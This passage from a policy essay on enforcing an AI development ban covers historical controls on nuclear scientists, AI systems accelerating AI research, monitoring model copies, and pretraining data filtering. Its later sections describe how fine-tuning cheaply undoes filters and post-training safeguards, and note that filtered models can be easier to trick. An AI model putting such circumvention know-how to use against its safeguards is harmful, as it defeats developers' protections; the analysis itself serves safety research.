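Real screening tests are probably less accurate than this. In all 57 studies the committee used to estimate accuracy, examiners asked about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. A screening question such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" is much vaguer. A trained spy may also be able to control the responses the machine records.

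The committee still thought polygraphs had some use, because people who believe the test works may confess or never apply for the job. But these benefits depend on the test's reputation, and officials who also believe it works may relax other precautions. The committee advised treating a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, shows how uncertain polygraph results can be. In December 1998 an examiner working for the Department of Energy decided that Lee had passed a polygraph about espionage. The FBI later read the same charts differently. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data before pleading guilty to one of them.

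The Department of Energy later revised its polygraph screening program, but *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to ending it.

### Closed cities and paid work

The Soviet Union kept many of its weapons scientists in closed cities, which had fences and guards and did not appear on public maps. The two main design laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had code names taken from larger cities many miles away. Outsiders needed a pass to enter. In return for the isolation, residents got better food and housing than most Soviet citizens.

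The state also decided who could go abroad. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. The government refused to let him collect it, saying he knew state secrets, although he had lost his clearance seven years earlier.

This system depended on the state's ability to pay. Government funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, and many scientists went months without wages. In late 1992 Russian officers at a Moscow airport stopped a group of missile specialists about to fly to North Korea. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70 killed himself after struggling to pay his staff.

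Foreign governments responded by paying for peaceful research. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Scientists proposed civilian projects, such as vaccines or lasers that detect pipeline leaks, and the center paid those whose projects it approved.

By 2012 about 74,000 people had taken part in the center's roughly 2,760 projects, which cost more than $860 million, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That is less than $12,000 per participant over 18 years, including equipment. Schweitzer, the center's first director, writes in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (2012) that it reached more than 30,000 former weapons scientists and received over $1 billion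 in international contributions. The Pentagon's threat reduction agency, DTRA (2022), gives a figure of about $1.5 billion for work in Russia.

Many scientists paid by the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) worked on its projects part time and stayed at institutes that did military research. According to the National Academies, American auditors warned in 1995 that these scientists might still spend some of their time on weapons.

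Auditors found worse problems in a parallel program run by the US Department of Energy. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Robinson (2008) told Congress that the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists. His office checked payment records for 6,453 people and found that 54 percent had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 15 percent were born in 1970 or later and so were unlikely to have worked on Soviet weapons. One project's proposal listed 27 staff, but the project eventually paid 152 people.

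Participants' backgrounds were difficult to verify because, according to laboratory officials, Russian law forbade asking about them. Officials at ten institutes also told the auditors that the program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so it was helping to keep weapons institutes going, although it was meant to reduce the danger from old weapons experts.

In August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the ISTC, which gave $25.5 million to over 11,000 scientists that year, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. That averages about $2,300 each. Russian officials considered the center's work finished, since most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died, and they worried about foreign espionage, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Schweitzer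 thinks the decisive problem was that no senior Russian official would champion the center. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

Donors can also withdraw from these centers. In January 2026 President Trump's memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) ordered the United States to leave the ISTC's sister center in Ukraine, but not the ISTC itself. The Ukrainian center has put over $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026).

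### Did the grants work?

The best evidence comes from Ball and Gerber's survey in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), which covered 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 percent among scientists who had received Western grants and 25 percent among those who had not.

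Half the sample had received Western grants, so the overall rate should be the average of the two groups' rates, 18.5 percent, but Ball gave it as 21 percent. This discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the grants at random. Western donors may have chosen scientists who already had good prospects or friends abroad, and so had less reason to move to North Korea. In a conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber partly answer this objection. They report that Russian grants made no difference to scientists' willingness to move, even though Russian funders presumably also favored good scientists. Contact with Western colleagues may therefore have mattered as much as the money.

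The survey also missed the country's nuclear weapons designers, the people who mattered most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, including the bomb laboratories. Among the scientists surveyed, those with a background in weapons research were neither more nor less willing to leave than the others, which is mildly reassuring. But scientists who said they would consider a job might not have taken it. The survey's funding also came through the ISTC program it was evaluating, and Ball worked at an American weapons laboratory.

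Few Russian weapons experts seem to have gone to work on other states' weapons programs. In *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Schweitzer, the ISTC's former director, reported that few had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, also considers the possibility that new nuclear states found their workers elsewhere. The grants may have kept Russian experts from going abroad, but patriotism, family ties and Russian border guards could also explain why few went.

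The suspected exception is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent three decades at the institute in Chelyabinsk-70. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Iran apparently brought him in to teach its engineers about fast-acting detonators. Danilenko denies helping Iran's nuclear program and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011). He specialized in using explosives to make tiny diamonds, which is a real civilian industry. If the accusation is true, a program that had reached tens of thousands of people still failed to stop one man with a legitimate specialty from helping Iran.

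### Interviews in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They questioned many of the weapons scientists, usually with Iraqi officials known as minders in the room. Iraq did not admit until July 1995 that it had produced germs and toxins for war, and even then it denied putting them into weapons.

The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had run Iraq's weapons programs. The Iraqi government, afraid of what he might reveal, blamed him for hiding information and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. It then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash program to make one nuclear bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection.

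Inspectors therefore learned more from Kamel's defection than from four years of interviews, mostly because of how the government reacted to it. Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. Outsiders paid much less attention to that statement, which turned out to be broadly right. He went back to Iraq in February 1996, and relatives killed him within days.

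When inspections resumed in November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave the inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Few scientists were willing to be interviewed on these terms. In one early attempt, two people refused to talk without a witness, according to UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews*. Reuters reported that by February 18, 2003, the main inspection team had held only three private interviews without a tape recorder, all in the week before its chief, Hans Blix, was due to report to the Security Council. The inspectors believed the recorders inhibited scientists as much as the Iraqi minders did.

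By March 7, Blix's team had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted its terms (CNN, 2003). In one of the later interviews, a senior scientist talked for about four hours without an Iraqi witness, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*.

Scientists interviewed without minders were still under pressure, because they and their families lived under Saddam Hussein. Blix told the Security Council that "undue influences" were hard to rule out anywhere inside Iraq, as quoted in PBS's *Findings of the U.N. Weapons Inspectors in Iraq*. Some American officials wanted inspectors to forcibly remove scientists who would not leave. Blix refused to abduct anyone, according to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*. He planned to request voluntary interviews abroad, but the inspectors left on March 18, the day before the invasion.

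After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so many of the scientists who had denied having any were probably telling the truth. The inspectors had no way to know that, because in a country that punishes disclosure, a scientist with nothing to report and one who is afraid to reveal a secret will give the same answer. Private interviews can give inspectors leads to check, but they are poor evidence that no covert project exists.

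### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got past the controls of several countries. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. His employers let him translate secret centrifuge documents and visit the enrichment plant. A colleague grew suspicious and reported him. In 1975 the firm moved Khan to less sensitive work. That December he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers.

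The Dutch government could have arrested A. Q. Khan. Ruud Lubbers, later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. Pakistan gave Khan his own laboratory. An Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had never received a proper summons.

Khan went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004 he confessed on television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him, though he then spent several years under house arrest. Vetting had failed to keep him away from the secrets, and afterwards no travel rule or criminal court could reach him because a state wanted his skills and protected him.

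Khan's customers still had to learn how to use what they bought. Libya seems to have ordered a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have operated it. Similarly, Pakistan's engineers needed several years to master a bomb design that the country reportedly received from China, even though the Chinese had already tested it.

### Knowledge that documents do not carry

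Some sociologists think this kind of difficulty could help make disarmament last. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is lost when the people who have it die, even if their documents survive. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work.

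In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years after work began, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical. Engineers had to mold explosives without cracks or bubbles and make crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

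MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a new recruit took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Even the best computer programs left out important physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but gave up. The United States had around eighty good designers in 1976, when the number peaked, and about fifty in the late 1980s.

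The third kind of evidence was how long later programs took. All the early ones needed more time than the Manhattan Project, even with help from earlier work:

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help from earlier programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 Los Alamos veterans and a manual they wrote from memory |
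| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training, and shredded but legible notes on implosion |

Britain tried to copy an American bomb that some of its own scientists had helped to design, but it still took longer than the Americans had. Those scientists knew what the parts should look like but often not how to make them. The explosive pieces shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team filled the gaps with plastic tape.

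The timings are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and some had less money or urgency than wartime America. Other countries' first tests also all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the missing skills were so important. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests despite having access to Los Alamos's documents, but it was deliberately trying an unfamiliar design.

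Iraq offers a better test, because it bought much of what earlier programs had to invent. By 1991 it had weapons-design software, vacuum furnaces and a press suitable for shaping explosives, but no finished bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this failure to a shortage of skilled people. The shortage was not the only cause, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 destroyed a reactor that might have supplied plutonium, which forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead.

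There are other reasons to doubt that people could forget how to build the bomb. Everyone now knows it is possible. Nuclear power, mining and the manufacture of armor-piercing weapons keep many of the relevant skills in use. Machines can also take over skilled work. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and now runs on equipment that any laboratory can buy.

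The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed their bomb only on paper, so they never faced the manufacturing problems that greatly delayed Britain and the Soviet Union. The experiment therefore does not directly refute this argument.

A group that wanted only a crude weapon might avoid many of those problems. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone who already had the plutonium could build one with kitchen mixing bowls and hand-shaped explosive. He later co-wrote a less alarming analysis that gave more weight to the skills required. Nobody is known to have tried the method he described.

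Dennis seems about right that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but does not stop a determined government. The same reasoning partly explains reported attempts to kill Iranian nuclear scientists. The delay is most useful if it gives inspectors or intelligence agencies time to find the program. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) similarly treats the loss of skills as only one part of lasting disarmament, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

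### Where the controls worked

Controls on nuclear scientists worked best when few people had the critical skills, because security officers can know fifty or eighty designers individually. When the United States extended polygraphs to 13,000 people, it faced the problem of false alarms. Officials running its aid program for Soviet scientists often could not tell who had worked on weapons. Small numbers did not guarantee security, though, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs belonged to a British mission of only a few dozen people.

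Control was also easier because most of these scientists worked for a few known employers. A government could put inspectors at the gate of Los Alamos or Arzamas-16, and a donor knew which institutes to visit. Governments lacked this advantage with Khan, who learned his secrets at a subcontractor with looser security, and with Danilenko, whose skills had a civilian market.

Above all, the scientists' own government had to support the controls. The Soviet Union could keep Sakharov in the country, but UN inspectors could not get honest private interviews with scientists in Iraq when its rulers opposed them. The International Science and Technology Center lasted in Russia only as long as Russia wanted it. Pakistan's government hired Khan for the skills that other countries were trying to keep from spreading.

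Personnel controls also never had to work alone, because a weapons scientist who escaped them still needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

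## Applying such controls to AI researchers

Once a covert project could do useful work on a few hidden chips, skilled people might be the only scarce input left, so AI researchers would need the closest watching. The more of them there are, the harder they would be to watch.

### Whom a state would have to watch

Scher and colleagues give several estimates, the largest more than 100,000 times the smallest. The last column of the table shows how many innocent people a check would flag if it were wrong about one person in a hundred, a far lower error rate than a polygraph's.

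| Group | Rough size | Innocent people flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People trusted to lead work on a frontier model | Under 150 | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| People with basic skills | Tens of millions | Hundreds of thousands |

The smallest figure, from one AI executive, counts people whom a company would trust with a very expensive project. More people could probably do the work. The conference figure may be too high, since conferences attract students and people from neighboring fields. The largest figure includes all software engineers. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* counts mainly researchers and engineers at top companies and estimates hundreds or low thousands. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable.

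How many people a state must watch depends on how much compute a violator needs. As long as a leading model takes around 100,000 chips, a covert project needs people who have managed training on that scale, and nearly all of them work for a handful of companies. If 16 chips are enough, a good university researcher might be able to do the work, so the state has to watch roughly everyone who takes part in AI research conferences. If one consumer graphics card were enough, it would have to watch anyone able to adapt published code. Methods that need less compute therefore both weaken the compute cap and increase the number of people to watch.

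Paying people to do other work also gets harder as the list grows. If Anyone Builds It suggests paying AI researchers to move to safer projects, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists, but only if the number stays in the hundreds or thousands. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each, which some top researchers would consider a pay cut, would cost $5 billion a year. The Moscow science center spent less than $1 billion on projects in 18 years. Money would also do little to persuade people who believe in the work. According to If Anyone Builds It, some prominent researchers and executives have said that destroying humanity is acceptable for the sake of progress.

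### China's travel restrictions

China already controls the movements of some AI researchers. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

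ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that new Chinese border rules took effect on September 15. Citizens who break the rules on exporting or importing technology can now be barred from leaving the country if the violation endangers industrial or technological security. Anyone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning. China's internet regulator said ordinary travelers had nothing to worry about.

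Two weeks later Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval for even a short trip. The people affected included founders of well-known startups. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which summarizes the report in Chinese, says the purpose was to keep technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. It adds that this was not a total travel ban, and that nobody knew whether the rule covered every restricted person's family.

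One cause was the $2 billion sale of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots, to the American company Meta. Beijing made Meta undo the deal. Officials now regard leading private-sector engineers as strategic assets and plan to add more people to the list, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Bloomberg story.

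The Chinese case shows that a government can quickly extend travel controls from weapons scientists to employees of private AI companies. It provides little evidence about whether such controls could enforce a ban, because China wants its researchers to keep working and the travel controls do not limit what they train inside the country.

Some of these powers could make a treaty harder to enforce. The draft treaty relies on whistleblowers and promises them and their families asylum. A Chinese engineer who wanted to report a secret project would find it much harder to leave if the engineer's husband and children also needed the state's permission to travel. Inspectors who wanted to interview scientists abroad, as the United Nations tried to do with Iraqis, would need permission from the same government. Both problems could arise in any country that adopted similar rules.

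Travel limits can also lead talented researchers to leave before the state notices them. Bloomberg concluded, according to InternetUA, that ambitious Chinese researchers may have to choose early in their careers between staying at home and moving abroad. If a government announced future controls on AI researchers, its best students would have a reason to leave before they took effect, unless the countries they might go to had the same controls.

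### The American rule on sharing technology

American export law restricts what people share but leaves most of them free to travel. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods with possible military uses, explaining controlled technology or showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export," and it requires a license if sending the same material abroad would require one.

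The rule does not apply to permanent residents, published information, or most university research intended for publication. It can stop a chip company from showing a foreign engineer a controlled manufacturing process without a license, but it doesn't cover the training methods that AI researchers have already put online.

A research ban could bring new methods under the deemed-export rule by forbidding their publication and adding them to the list of controlled technology. Even then, the rule would only stop knowledge from passing between people of different nationalities, so two Americans could go on developing a forbidden method together. Like China's travel limits, the rule protects a national lead, but a ban on superintelligence would have to stop a country's own citizens from using what they know at home.

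### AI systems that do the research

All these controls assume that people do the research, but AI is doing more and more of it. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

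On the main measurement, an index that combines many tests, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it.

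That guess is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would need to see this kind of information, and companies would have the same reason to withhold it.

METR found that people were still necessary because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

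If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability rises through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and compute for experiments, and Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

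speed of improvement in methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays the same, it takes four to nine times as much labor to improve methods two to three times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses the real speedup is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about twelvefold.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, used a different method and got a lower figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and from this Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

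Even at Cotra's rough figure, AI could undo much of what a ban achieved. Scher guessed that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. AI that multiplied the remaining researchers' labor by ten would cancel out a cut to 10 percent. But the researchers would still be short of chips. By the same formula, a group with all the labor it wanted but only 1 percent of the experiment compute would find better methods at a tenth of the speed. A compute cap might therefore continue to slow research after AI had taken over the work. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

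### A test of research skill

The METR assessment covers a whole company, so it cannot show which research skills AI has acquired. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to decide what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, a skill whose rarity helps make good researchers scarce.

The study tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended research problems, including choosing training data and training language models. The model under test only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same second AI system always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, or after 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts, many of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used the same coding system under the same limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and the study used the best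 human attempt for comparison.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

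The problems gave quick, clear feedback, unlike much frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no acceleration in the quality of the models' final results when they ignored the compute used; it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. AI systems have recently become much quicker at finding good answers, but the quality of those answers hasn't made a similar jump.

The small amount of computing the study used is also a concern for anyone enforcing a ban. Forty hours on one H100, at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, comes to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. The 16 chips that anyone could hold unmonitored could complete about 3,500 such attempts a year. These figures leave out the chips that run the AI researcher and the AI coder, which the study did not count toward the 40 hours. A covert project would also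 have to find those chips, or use a model that someone else was running.

### Watching copies of a model

Most personnel controls cannot be applied to an AI researcher because it is a computer file. It has no passport to check or employer to audit, and a government cannot redirect it to vaccine work with a grant. Anyone with the file and enough chips can start a thousand copies and delete them the same day. Governments would have to control the file and the chips that run it, and they may not know where either is.

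As Scher mentions, watching AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. Watching a human researcher closely means reading private messages, questioning colleagues and restricting travel, perhaps for decades, and most of the people watched would never have broken the law. An AI model has no legal right to privacy or free movement. Inspectors could record everything it wrote, including its step-by-step reasoning, which nobody can do with a person.

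The objections would remain, because a record of what a model writes usually includes what its users typed. A government that scanned every conversation for forbidden research would also read people's medical questions and business plans.

### Would the knowledge fade under a ban?

MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that nuclear weapons skills might die out with the people who had them. AI researchers have unwritten skills too. Practitioners cited by Scher say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that researchers learn to recognize the promising ones partly by running large experiments. A ban would stop those experiments, so after ten or twenty years few people would have recent experience of a very large training run.

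*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tries to measure a related kind of judgment. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, and the study selected 92 pairs in which they clearly preferred one proposal. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, chance could move a score by about ten points either way. Judging safety proposals may also differ from judging ways to make AI more capable. Still, the result suggests that experts share some judgment that the model lacked.

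Know-how would fade less in AI research than in weapons work, because a training program's code already contains most of the instructions and a computer can carry them out. The draft treaty would also keep related skills in use, because it allows AI research for medicine and other specific applications.

An AI model's skills do not fade. If Claude Opus 5.5 can choose experiments as well as an expert in 2026, a stored copy could still do so in 2050 on any hardware that runs it. The skill most likely to disappear is managing enormous training runs, which a covert project working on a few chips would have little need for.

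### Why the date of a ban matters

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. If the treaty did so, enforcement would mainly mean watching people. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a later ban would be harder to carry out, restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

The time for an early ban may be running out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has another threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.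 Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that it already has.

Forecasts of what comes next are much less reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that their eight problems represent frontier research and that the trend continues. Cotra's own naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

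A ban that began at the end of 2026 would have to cover both people and AI systems. Human experts still do the most important parts of the research, so interviews and limits on their work could slow a covert project. But AI models that can do some of the experts' work are already on sale, and the draft treaty would let companies keep offering existing models. Governments would have to withdraw the most capable ones or check what every customer asked them to do. Neither measure would work for a model that someone had already stolen or published for anyone to download.

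## Restricting the data that AI systems learn from

A government that cannot watch every researcher or every copy of a capable model could try to limit the data that new models learn from. Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to cover data as well as compute and methods, because progress in one can make up for limits on the others. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better training text accounted for most of the gain since 2019. But data is easy to copy, so a limit can work only on data that few people hold.

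| Kind of data | Who holds it | Can anyone recall it? | What a limit would slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | Anyone who has downloaded it | No | General capability |
| Code | Public websites, and companies with private code | Not the public part | Mainly programming and AI research |
| Specialist scientific data | Laboratories and public databases | Only what they have not yet published | One field |
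| Outputs of stronger models | The company running the model, and customers who save its answers | No, but the company can stop supplying more | General capability, up to about the stronger model's level |
| Training environments | AI companies and their suppliers, with some public | Only the private ones, and others can build new ones | The skills they test |

A training environment is a set of tasks with a program that scores each attempt, such as a programming problem with tests that the code must pass. AI companies use these environments to train models by trial and error.

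Web text is the hardest of these to withdraw. Anyone can download collections of hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If a government ordered websites to delete them, copies would remain on private drives in many countries, and a covert project would need only one. Public code is hard to withdraw for the same reason. Much of the research aims only to leave one dangerous subject out of a model's training.

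### Leaving out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons, and used related but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need approval under the draft treaty.

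An AI model drew up the filter's list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. The strict version discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training text. A milder version sent suspect documents from the last stage of training to a second program, trained on labeled examples to tell risky biology from ordinary biology. That program let almost half of them back in. This two-step filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

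The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge is flawed because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, when random guessing should score 25. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer by such tricks. In the harder version of the test, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered data did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

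The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid the rival safeguard.

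That is a large improvement, but undoing the filter is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack took about ten hours on a single H200 chip and cost about $50. The hidden 16-chip cluster could run the same attack in under an hour. The training text may be harder to get than the chips, since the specialist documents and the test built with them cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data.

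Filtering gave no protection when the model was given the information it needed. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each summary along with its question. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, stopped models from using the supplied information, but no defense worked against fine-tuning and supplied information combined.

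Filtering also seems to work better on some targets than others. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies. Skill at AI research is probably somewhere in between, because it includes precise facts about training methods but also programming, mathematics and judgment, which a model can learn from a huge range of text.

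### Stronger filters

Later experiments made filters more precise. An otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and models learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed single tokens instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as the subject to filter out and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

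On medical text, the largest filtered model did no better than an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because a ban mostly concerns models far larger than these.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained a model to predict medical text badly while it learned everything else. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model whose training data had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the attack would cost about $1,000. Nobody has shown that the factor applies there, but even $1,000 would not stop a small group.

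Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of their performance on virus proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, and most of the data an attacker would need is already public.

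All these methods work only if the developer wants to keep certain knowledge out of the model. A covert project that trained its own model would not filter its data. Filtering helps enforce a ban mainly by limiting what someone gains by stealing or downloading a legally made model.

### Tiers for new biological data

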